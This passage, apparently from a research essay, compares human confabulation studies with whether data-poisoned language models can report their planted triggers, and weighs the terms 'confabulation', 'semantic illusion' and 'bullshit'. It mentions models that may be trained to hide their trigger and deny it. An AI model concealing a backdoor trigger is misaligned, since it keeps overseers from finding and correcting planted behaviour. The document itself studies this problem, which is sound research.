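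Binder and colleagues set a stricter condition: knowledge is introspective only if it originates in internal states and cannot be found in or derived from the training data. Since the poisoned examples contain both the trigger and the payload, naming the planted phrase would never qualify, even if the model had read it from its trigger mechanism. Naming a fragment or substitute that nobody planted might qualify. The condition is useful in an experiment because it excludes recitation, but it would be too strict as a definition for people, because someone who feels hungry is introspecting even if anyone could have predicted the hunger from when they last ate.

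### The case for keeping the comparison

Some of these differences come from the experiments that researchers chose to compare. For example, people tend to prefer the letters in their own names, but Wilson and Dunn report that people rating letters generally don't mention having thought of their names. The preference presumably doesn't come from a single event, and one's name isn't an obvious reason for liking a letter.

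Hypnosis may be an even better parallel. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, list hypnotised adults among the healthy people whom researchers have described as confabulating. Suppose a hypnotist told somebody to open a window when they heard a certain word, and to forget the instruction. The word would work much like a trigger. It would be arbitrary, someone else would have planted it, and the person might not remember how.

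The comparison can also be useful even if people and models share no mechanism. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. As Šekrst and Geld recount, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and that he had been responding to small changes in the questioner's posture. The same control makes sense for a horse, a person or a language model, because it removes a way of getting the right answer without the ability being tested. Maier's decoy and Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders work on the same principle.

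The human results are therefore useful for designing controls but of little use for predicting how models will behave. We can't infer how often a poisoned model will name its trigger from the fact that no shopper mentioned position, and the success of Shen and colleagues' models isn't evidence that people could learn to report the influence of position.

### Is "confabulation" the right word?

Pantsar and Fabry argue that the word "confabulation" doesn't help explain chatbots' factual mistakes. Researchers have applied it to symptoms of dementia, to patients who deny that they are blind, and to healthy people in experiments on decisions, and have never agreed on a definition. Some journalists use it more narrowly, to mean filling a gap in memory, but Pantsar and Fabry reply that chatbots have no memories of personal experiences that could have gaps. They also think a main purpose of confabulation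 in people is to make sense of events that matter to them, and they see no evidence that chatbots share this purpose.

The objection about memory matters little here, because "confabulation", as applied to stated triggers, means giving an account of a cause without access to the real one. The students who explained why they had said "Tide" did this even though they remembered the word pairs. The objection about belief is more serious. Pantsar and Fabry quote a definition by Bortolotti and Cox in which the person genuinely believes the story, and researchers disagree about whether language models believe anything. Chacón Sartori avoids this problem by saying that models may show a "structural analog" of confabulation, meaning plausible explanations unconnected to the real causes. Researchers can check for that without deciding what a model believes.

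Researchers still have to consider whether a model's answer is sincere. A model might name the wrong phrase because it has no access to its trigger, which would be confabulation, or because somebody trained it to hide the trigger. The two answers could look identical. When an experiment tricks people, researchers can reveal the trick and see whether the participants are surprised, but a model's expressions of surprise may just reflect its training. Researchers could instead look for other evidence of concealment, such as training examples that reward denial.

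Some computer scientists define "confabulation" differently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for a wrong answer that persists however researchers run the model, for example because the training data lacked the information. If the model has the information but still answers wrongly, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion". If a poisoned model named the wrong trigger but a better prompt brought out the right one, that mistake would be a semantic illusion. A lucky correct guess would not count as confabulation because the definition covers only wrong answers, although Nisbett and Wilson warned about such guesses.

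Other writers prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index to measure a model's indifference to truth, and applies the term to half-truths and evasive wording as well as false statements. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, argues that ChatGPT produces bullshit even when what it writes is true, because it never tries to represent the world.

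Calling a model's answers "bullshitting" avoids treating a true answer as proof of good reasoning. But it requires showing that the model is indifferent to truth, which is as hard to establish as belief. The term also applies equally to every answer a model gives, so a poisoned model that named its trigger would be bullshitting whether it consulted the mechanism or guessed. "Confabulation" at least separates these two cases, provided that it describes only how the model reached its answer and implies nothing about what the model believes.
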